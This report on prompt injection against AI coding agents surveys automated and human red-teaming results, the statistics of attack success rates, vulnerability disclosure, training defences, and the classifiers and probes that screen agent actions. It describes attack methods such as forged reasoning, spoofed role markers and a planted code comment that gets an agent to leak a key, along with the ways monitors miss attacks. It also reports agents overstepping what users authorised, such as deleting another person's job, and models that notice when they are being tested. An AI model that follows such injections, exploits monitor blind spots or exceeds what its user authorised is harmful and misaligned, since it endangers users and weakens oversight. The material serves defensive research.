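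In this contest, automated checks reject attacks that rely on access a real attacker wouldn't have, such as editing the user's own instruction file. The attacker faces many different defenders because attackers trained against only one tended to settle on a single trick.

Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red against a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. A GPT-5.5 attacker without GPT-Red's training matched it on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

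GPT-5.6's training included some of GPT-Red's attacks. In a later test on the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. The test was demanding because those scenarios were not in the training. However, a different attacker might succeed more often, since GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red.

### What people find

The IPIArena scenarios come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Participants found 8,648 such attacks, including some against every model.

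The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was lower in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in other tool use (4.82%). The coding scenarios used real repositories and transcripts, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may resemble the models' safety training. Most of the models ran without the reasoning they would normally write, so the rates may differ for coding agents in everyday use.

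The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Testers who want attacks that work on many models would therefore do better to develop them against the most resistant model available.

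One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, since attacks that relied on a quirk of one product would not have worked so widely.

People and machines also found the same flaw. Forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues studied with role probes, succeeded in 4.3% of attempts in the competition, the highest rate of the 27 strategies. GPT-Red discovered it independently during training. Since unrelated methods found the same weakness, it's reasonable to expect that real attackers will find it too.

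Studies disagree on whether people or programs are better attackers. OpenAI's research summary *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite when they compared participants in their own competition with the evolutionary search. On 29 test cases that both attempted, the participants beat all of them and the search beat 69%.

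GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than that search, but the two studies also counted human successes differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a human success if any participant succeeded. Their best individual participant succeeded in 75% of cases, only slightly more than the search. OpenAI's human figure is an average, which beginners pull down. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

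### What an attack success rate counts

The same model can have very different attack success rates on the same set of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example because several studies attacked it using IPIArena.

| What the rate measures for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Human attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Previously successful attacks, from all models, that worked when rerun | 2.5% |
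| Scenarios that PIMiner beat within ten tries | 4.8% |
| Scenarios that at least one person beat | 35.1% |

The lowest figure describes a typical attempt by a typical participant. The highest counts how many of the 37 scenarios in the competition's main rounds had a working attack that someone could find. The highest figure is more relevant to a company worried about a patient attacker, who can keep trying after any number of failures.

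Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on real-world vulnerability to a single injection, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and real attackers usually can't. The bound holds for an average attempt, but a skilled attacker can exceed it. PIMiner succeeded on its first try in 28.6% of tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.0% of human attempts, although this followed practice runs on that model.

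An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. A program can check reliably whether a fake key reached an outside server. A language model has to judge vaguer criteria, such as whether the agent's reply concealed the attack, and it can make mistakes. When Wallace and colleagues ran the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, the only apparent success turned out to be a grading error.

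### What a result of zero means

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, the default in Claude Code on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test had 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, nor against Claude Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode, which OpenAI has since updated.

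Willison described these as "big claims". How big depends on what 720 failures can establish. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success.

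But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that detects a particular trick once will probably detect it every time. At the extreme, if all ten runs always have the same outcome, the test amounts to 72 trials and the bound rises to about 4%.

The truth lies somewhere between, depending on the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. The standard formula for the effective number of trials is

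*n*_eff = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

The formula gives 720 independent attempts when ρ is 0 and 72 when ρ is 1. We can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, but results from the human competition suggest a value. About 1% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded, yet at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the researchers reran them, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. If ρ were also 0.5 here, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.3%.

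Even a low bound leaves room for trouble when attackers can try many times. Anthropic reports that the same attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards. If that average covers the three Claude models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Suppose an attacker plants such an injection where 1,000 agents will each read it once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

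1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, the upper bound for auto mode under the most favorable assumption, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is illustrative because attempts with identical wording are not fully independent. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

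The other limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't change that. The attacks came from a search against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so every model in the evaluation faced attacks tailored to a different target. This makes the comparison between Claude and GPT-5.6 more informative, but it also makes the test easier to withstand than an adaptive attack on Opus 5 in auto mode would be. In the human competition, attacks developed against one model were usually much less effective against a more resistant one.

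Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported that the confused environment attack on Claude Code, which was not in the test set, had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a few runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five, three of five and four of five. Three successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, so the percentages are very imprecise. The successes still show that the zero result on the test set did not extend to every attack.

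The two results don't contradict each other. Trajectory Labs' test is good evidence that ready-made injections seldom work on this product. To learn how well the product resists an attacker who studies it, a tester would have to attack auto mode directly and keep revising the attacks.

### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor privately, and some vendors pay for reports through a bug bounty. Model-level flaws in coding agents may not fit what these programs accept. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biological threats. The program sends technical vulnerabilities, such as misconfigured servers and database attacks, to a separate channel. Its descriptions of these two categories don't mention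 a flaw like a code comment that makes an agent leak a key.

Participants in the bounty also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This keeps dangerous techniques out of circulation, but it also prevents outsiders from learning from the findings or checking how well a fix works.

A CVE is a public number that identifies a flaw in a particular product so that customers can tell whether they are affected. Vendors often assign CVEs for their own products, so a flaw may not get one if the vendor doesn't accept it as a vulnerability. GhostApproval, for example, received CVEs from Amazon and Cursor but not from Anthropic, which rejected the report.

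The numbering system suits a harness-level flaw like that one because a specific version contains the fix, whereas no specific version fixes a model's tendency to obey 1% of injections. A model-level flaw is therefore easier to number when it combines with a design error that the vendor can correct, such as letting the model decide whether its own command needs approval.

Anthropic's response to Rehberger's report shows why vendors and researchers disagree. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. It held that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating system isolation and limits on network access. Rehberger objected that this was inconsistent with advertising an attack success rate of 0.00%.

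Both sides agree about the engineering. Willison, like Rehberger, considers a sandbox the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. They disagree about what users have been led to expect. Anthropic's announcement warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but it also presented the zero as evidence that the product was safe enough to become the default. Crosley seems right that a classifier can't be guaranteed to stop every attack, and that a result from 72 scenarios should not have been treated as a property of the product.

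Deciding what to publish is also harder than with ordinary software. Publishing a software bug does little harm once users have installed a patch, but a successful injection may still work on other vendors' models and on the same vendor's next one. Dziemian and colleagues therefore gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and shared the full collection with the British and American government institutes. The only attacks they published were 95 on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. OpenAI likewise keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Wang and colleagues, however, released PIMiner's code, arguing that developers need such tools to test their agents and that its strategies build on published techniques.

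## Making the model itself more resistant

A vendor can't patch a model the way it patches a harness, but it can train the model to resist attacks or change how the model receives text from different sources. A company that rents a model through the vendor's servers usually can't do either, but it can add security rules to the prompt.

### Teaching the instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to teach models the instruction hierarchy. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflicted. A conflicting instruction might ask for the opposite of what the system prompt required, or for an unrelated task.

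Training needs examples where the user's request conflicts with the system text and examples where it doesn't, because a model trained only on conflicts could score well by ignoring users altogether. Suppose the system text forbids changes to a project's release scripts. If the user asks for a repair to the date function, there is no conflict and the model should make it. If the user also asks for a new version number in a release script, the model should repair the function and decline to edit the script.

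*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) teaches this through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system text, so the model being trained had to work out whether there was a conflict before it could earn the reward.

IH-Challenge, a 2026 training set by Guo and colleagues, adds an attacker. According to Wallace and colleagues' work on GPT-Red, each conversation has an instruction in a high-ranking message and an empty slot in a lower-ranking one. The attacker fills the slot with text meant to make the model break the instruction, and a program then checks the model's answer. In the example above, the program would only have to check whether the release script had changed.

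A model could still do well on such examples by learning which requests look suspicious instead of checking who made them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy* makes this harder by using each pair of conflicting instructions twice, with the system and user roles swapped. Suppose one instruction is to list files alphabetically and the other is to list them in reverse order. A program can write both answers, and the correct one depends on which instruction has the system role. A model that always lists the files alphabetically gets only one of the two examples right.

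Swapping the roles doesn't prevent other shortcuts. Because the system message normally comes first, a model could learn to obey the earliest instruction. Unless some examples contain imitation markers, the model could also learn to trust any marker it sees, as in Edelman and colleagues' toy experiment. Both training methods also use only conflicts between system and user text, but a coding agent is more likely to encounter hostile instructions in a tool result.

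OpenAI's training with GPT-Red covers tool results. Wallace and colleagues generated new attacks because collections of known attacks are small, and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

Forged reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. Wallace and colleagues report that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities and that they also tested for needless refusals, but their announcement gives no scores for either.

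### Training on a good answer and a bad one

Ordinary supervised training shows a model only the answer it should give. *SecAlign* (2024) also shows it the answer an attacker wants, and trains it to prefer the first. For a coding agent, one training example might contain:

- **Input, *x*:** the developer's request to fix the date function, followed by the source file, in which a comment asks AI assistants to send the project's configuration to an outside address.
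- **Preferred answer, *y*₊:** an edit that corrects the off-by-one error.
- **Rejected answer, *y*₋:** a tool call that sends the configuration.

These pairs require no human labelling. A developer can take two examples from an existing training set and insert the second example's instruction into the first example's data. The first example's answer becomes the preferred answer, and the second's becomes the rejected one.

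*May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that SecAlign learns from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that minimizes the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ) ] )

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in the probabilities counts.

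At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct edit 4 times as likely and the leak 100 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.44 with β = 0.1. Most of that drop comes from making the leak less likely, which supervised training on the correct edit would do only indirectly.

*May I have your Attention?* reports that SecAlign cut the success rate of both handwritten attacks and GCG's gradient search to about zero. But it also presents attacks designed around the architecture of models trained this way, and reports that they break the defense. SecAlign's developers used an improved version to train MetaSecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model that they described as more robust than existing commercial products. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search nearly always beat that model.

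SecAlign also relies on a filter that removes reserved tokens from untrusted data, so some of its protection against forged markers comes from the harness. The filter would not remove the ordinary tokens that Zhan and colleagues used in place of markers.

This training also has a drawback for coding agents that hardly affects document summarizers. It teaches the model to ignore any instruction in the data, but a developer may reasonably ask an agent to follow the setup steps in a README, which requires obeying some of the instructions in the file. Training pairs for coding agents would have to include such cases, or the agent would become safer partly by becoming less useful.

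### Building the role into the input

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Tong Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the model a second signal of where text came from, besides the role labels that an attacker can imitate. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it, ISE learns one vector each for system, user and data text and adds it to every token with that role:

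*v* = *e*(token) + *s*(role)

With this design, a forged marker in a source file would still have the marker's vector *e*, but the marker and every word after it would also have the role vector *s* for data. The attacker can't change that role vector by choosing different characters.

This works only if the server assigns each role from its own record of where the text came from. If it scanned the finished stream for markers instead, a forged reserved token would mislead both the server and the model. The model also has to learn to rely on the role vector over wording and markers. If all three agree in every training example, training does not reward the model for preferring the role vector.

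Zhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested forged markers on models without role vectors, so their experiments don't show how much ISE would help. A direct test would keep the forged marker and change only the role vector. If the attack worked equally well with the data vector and the system vector, the model would not be using the role vector.

Giving each role its own input stream would go further, because a marker written in one stream couldn't start a message in another. But the model would still have to combine information from the streams, since an agent can't repair a file without using its contents. A false diagnosis in an error message could therefore still mislead the agent.

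*Steering Instruction Hierarchies* also describes FocalLoRA, which retrains only the attention heads that are most sensitive to conflicting instructions and leaves the input unchanged. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Retraining only some of them takes less compute than retraining the whole model, but it still requires access to the model's weights.

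### Security rules in the prompt

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies* reports that simply telling a model about the instruction hierarchy does little to improve its performance on IHEval, a benchmark with conflicts between system text, user text, conversation history and tool output.

Specific rules can do more, at least for some models. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorized purchases and data leaks. It then added a policy listing the actions that the model must ask the user about first. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model had apparently learned most of this caution in training.

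*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) develops much more detailed rules for coding agents. Each set of rules is a skill of up to 10,000 characters, or about 2,400 tokens. An agent normally loads a skill only when it seems relevant, but SkillShield puts the whole text in the system prompt at the start because a malicious first request might otherwise keep the model from loading it.

A language model writes the rules in advance. It either lists warning signs of known attacks, such as particular commands and file paths, or analyzes why an unprotected agent complied with harmful requests. It then condenses its notes into a single document that describes the threats, how to detect them and when to refuse.

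The researchers tested SkillShield on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. They wrote the rules using half of the cases and tested them on the other half. Without rules, the agents carried out harmful actions in 67.4% of cases. The table shows the rate with rules of different scope.

| What the rules cover | Written from known attacks | Written from the agent's failures |
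|---|---|---|
| All 27 kinds of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| A group of related kinds | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One kind | 14.5% | 10.1% |

An operator can get the lowest rates only by knowing in advance which kind of attack to expect. A general-purpose coding agent would need the broadest rules, which did about as well as Llama Guard 3 (42.7%), a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. SkillShield was better at preventing agents from writing malware. The broadest rules based on known attacks cut the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

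Broad rules did worse partly because the model dropped useful details when it condensed its notes. When the researchers instead pasted together the rules for individual attacks and cut the result to the same length, the success rate for groups of related attacks fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

The average for the broadest rules also obscures a large difference between models. With these rules, which were written from failures, gpt-oss-120b carried out only 7.4% of the harmful actions, while the other five models averaged 46.7%. But it refused just 0.1% of the requests. In the remaining 92.5%, it tried to comply and failed. These failures reduce harm, but a prompt that causes them may also interfere with legitimate work.

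The study can't rule this out, because it didn't measure whether agents completed legitimate tasks. It checked only whether they refused 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. With rules based on known attacks, the average refusal rate was at most 0.14%. Rules based on failures could cause more refusals, and one set made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks. These rules describe suspicious intent more broadly, and some legitimate requests fit the description.

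The study also didn't separately test prompt injection through project files. RedCode gives the agent the harmful request as its task, and SkillShield's opening instruction is to refuse when the user's request is harmful. In an injection attack, the user's request is harmless. Putting the harmful request in the task also makes the comparison with Spotlighting unfair, because Spotlighting marks off untrusted data and isn't meant to stop harmful users.

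An attacker can partly overcome these rules by rewording the request. When the researchers wrapped the requests in personas and hypothetical scenarios, the agents carried out 47.8% of the harmful actions even with the broadest rules written from failures. The researchers had not tailored these attacks to the rules, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Wu and colleagues recommend SkillShield as a lightweight first layer and note that checks at execution time enforce a policy more strongly. *CARI*'s tests of prompt policies suggest a similar limit, since the policy that stopped most attacks also blocked many legitimate requests.

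### What recent system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers two tests of indirect prompt injection.

In the internal test, OpenAI used its automated GPT-Red evaluations and averaged the results over every query. The model resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI doesn't state whether production safeguards were on. The company had used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so the test mainly measures how well the model resists the kind of attacker it trained against.

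Gray Swan ran the external test with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions in early 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios included coding, other tool use and operating a computer, but the card gives only a combined figure.

The 8.5% and 0.21% figures are compatible because the first is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the second is the average success rate for a single query from a different attacker. Each figure is useful only for comparison with an earlier model in the same test, and both comparisons show a large improvement.

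Anthropic's results for coding are harder to interpret. Its June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. On coding safety tests, though, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analyzed the card, cites a 0.41% success rate for coding injections, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker in that test could adapt and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

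If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, attacks failed in almost all of them, even after 200 attempts. If it is instead the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance would be lower. For example, VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate was 78.6%, so the model apparently resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of the scenarios.

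With safeguards on, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. But in a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A good coding result therefore may not hold when the agent also operates a browser or a desktop.

A new model may be less resistant than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that the company had to adjust how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after finding the model less resistant to jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this passage, along with OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than usual, which would make published attack success rates too low.

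### Learned patterns or real source tracking

Falling attack success rates could mean that models are getting better at tracking where text comes from, or that they have learned to recognize more kinds of attack. The difference matters most when an attack is new, because a model that tracks sources should still resist it, while one that relies on recognizing known patterns may not.

Most of the direct evidence suggests that models learn to resist particular patterns of attack. When Edelman and colleagues trained copies of Qwen on one kind of misleading cue, the copies gained little or no resistance to the other kind. SecAlign's successor stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks but failed against new ones found by search. GPT-5.6's resistance to forged reasoning improved after GPT-Red discovered that attack and OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training.

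Some evidence also suggests that the training generalizes. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on attacks that came from Gray Swan's competitions rather than from GPT-Red. OpenAI may have seen some of these attacks before, since Gray Swan gave companies the attacks on their own models after an earlier competition. The card's jailbreak tests address this problem by taking half of their prompts from an attacker that had produced no training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates there too, but a model can refuse a harmful request without identifying who made it.

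A model's reasoning can suggest that it checked the source of a text. In one example that Wallace and colleagues published, GPT-5.6 reads a search result containing forged reasoning and writes, "We have weird injected tool output instructions, ignore." This identifies the text as tool output but also calls it "weird", so the model may have noticed the style before the source.

A model can have a low attack success rate without reliably tracking sources. Claude Opus 5 withstood all of Trajectory Labs' injections in auto mode, but it obeyed the impostor as often as the real user in Edelman and colleagues' role spoofing test, which favored the attacker.

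GPT-Red's training is probably broad enough to make many practical attacks harder, whichever explanation is right. OpenAI could test whether it also teaches source tracking by repeating its injection tests with harmless tasks and adding Edelman and colleagues' control condition, in which the real user asks for the same thing.

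## Screening what the agent reads and does

Even a well-trained model follows some injected instructions, so vendors also run separate checks while the agent works. Input checks examine the text that tools return before the agent acts on it, and output checks examine each tool call before the harness runs it.

### Comparing the model's attribution with the true source

The server running the model has a record of where each message came from, so it could catch role spoofing if it could also determine which source the model attributed the message to. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that makes this comparison.

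The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent a quoted passage. The model named the wrong source only when an injection had fooled it, so a wrong answer indicated a successful injection. But the extra questions take a lot of computation, and an attacker who expects them can write injections that influence the answers. Such injections cut detection from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

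Ye and colleagues had trained their role probes on single messages and left open whether such probes could detect attacks. Edelman and colleagues then trained each of their probes on 86,650 whole conversations. Each conversation had the usual markers and a plausible order of user, assistant and tool messages, but its content was random tokens. The probe learned to distinguish eight tokens inside each conversation's tool messages from eight inside its user or assistant messages.

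Training the probe on random text, with no injections or coherent sentences, worked better than training it on realistic conversations. A likely reason is that random text has no style, so the probe can't learn to recognize typical tool output and has to rely on the model's internal representation of who is speaking.

The probe scores each token in a tool result by how strongly the model treats it as coming from someone else, and the whole result gets the highest of these scores. Surrounding an injection with harmless text therefore doesn't lower the result's score.

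The probes detected more than 99% of attacks on both models, with no false positives. The test used 2,156 clean runs and only those injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. That result depends on choosing the best threshold after seeing the scores. In another test, with the threshold fixed in advance, the probes flagged all 1,000 injected conversations and none of the 1,000 clean ones on each model. They also caught every injection written to defeat direct questioning.

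A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 conversations could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.4%. Even a much lower rate matters, because attacks are rare. If one item in 3.3 million contains an attack, as in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub search, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack, even if it caught every attack.

Gupta and Tembey had much weaker results with role probes. They trained their probes on single documents and averaged the score over up to 16 tokens instead of taking the highest. They also tested injections in general, many of which may not impersonate anyone, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Edelman and colleagues built more than 100 probes per model using Ye and colleagues' method, and even the best did worse than their own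 probe. Probes trained on examples of injections also did worse than theirs.

The detector needs the model's activations, so only a vendor or someone running an open-weight model can install it. It detects only role spoofing, so it would miss a false diagnosis like those in *CARI*. The tests did not include injections designed to evade the detector.

### How auto mode checks an agent

Claude Code's auto mode screens both the agent's input and its output. According to Anthropic, a probe on the company's servers scans file contents, web pages, command output and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the agent still reads the hostile text and can ignore the warning.

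The approval classifier then examines what the agent tries to do. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without this check. It also allows edits inside the project, because the developer can review and undo them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the actions that can do the most damage skip the classifier.

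The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model decides in a single token whether to block an action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage, but if the model decides to block one, it reviews the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the last instruction changes.

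The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. By default, it trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It also has to decide whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

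When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

When an agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent receives its task as a user message, so anything the first agent invented would look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

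### Why the classifier doesn't read tool results

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the tool results and everything the agent wrote about its own actions.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier never reads the file, so that explanation can't influence its decision. It can block the call simply because the agent is trying to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. Removing the agent's own text serves a similar purpose, because that text might include a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action, which could lead the classifier to allow it.

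When Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier, adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The choice prevents the classifier from checking facts. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

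OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees tool results and the main agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up but not change anything. It could therefore check where the job number came from, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. It reviews far fewer actions, because commands that stay within the sandbox need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied 7.

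In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers running outside code, leaking secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletion and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block. Anthropic used different cases, so the two companies' results don't show which design is better.

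### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first column of results shows the rate at which the classifier blocked harmless actions, and the other two show the rates at which it allowed dangerous ones.

| Stage | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
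|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false positives but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. Without the second stage, the classifier would block about one harmless call in twelve, and many users would probably turn it off. With it, the false positive rate is 0.4%, so an agent that makes 200 harmless calls still has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. This is why auto mode lets the agent continue after a denial.

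Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result at 95% confidence:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the formula gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses. For the 1,000 synthetic thefts, it gives 4.4% to 7.3%.

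The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, so the result may be better than it would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. In these misses, the classifier found apparent approval but didn't check whether it covered the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites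 a benchmark of deliberately vague requests in which automated permission systems also missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

### What people do with approval prompts

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how users would otherwise review the agent's actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a large improvement for users who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who carefully review every action. The evidence suggests that few people review that carefully.

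By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. The comparison is imperfect, since most commands are routine, while people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, which is hard to reconcile with careful review.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem to be less careful with its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

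Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more prompts. The answers are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

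Repeated approval is poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A tool that learned from these approvals could give standing permission to actions the user approved without paying attention.

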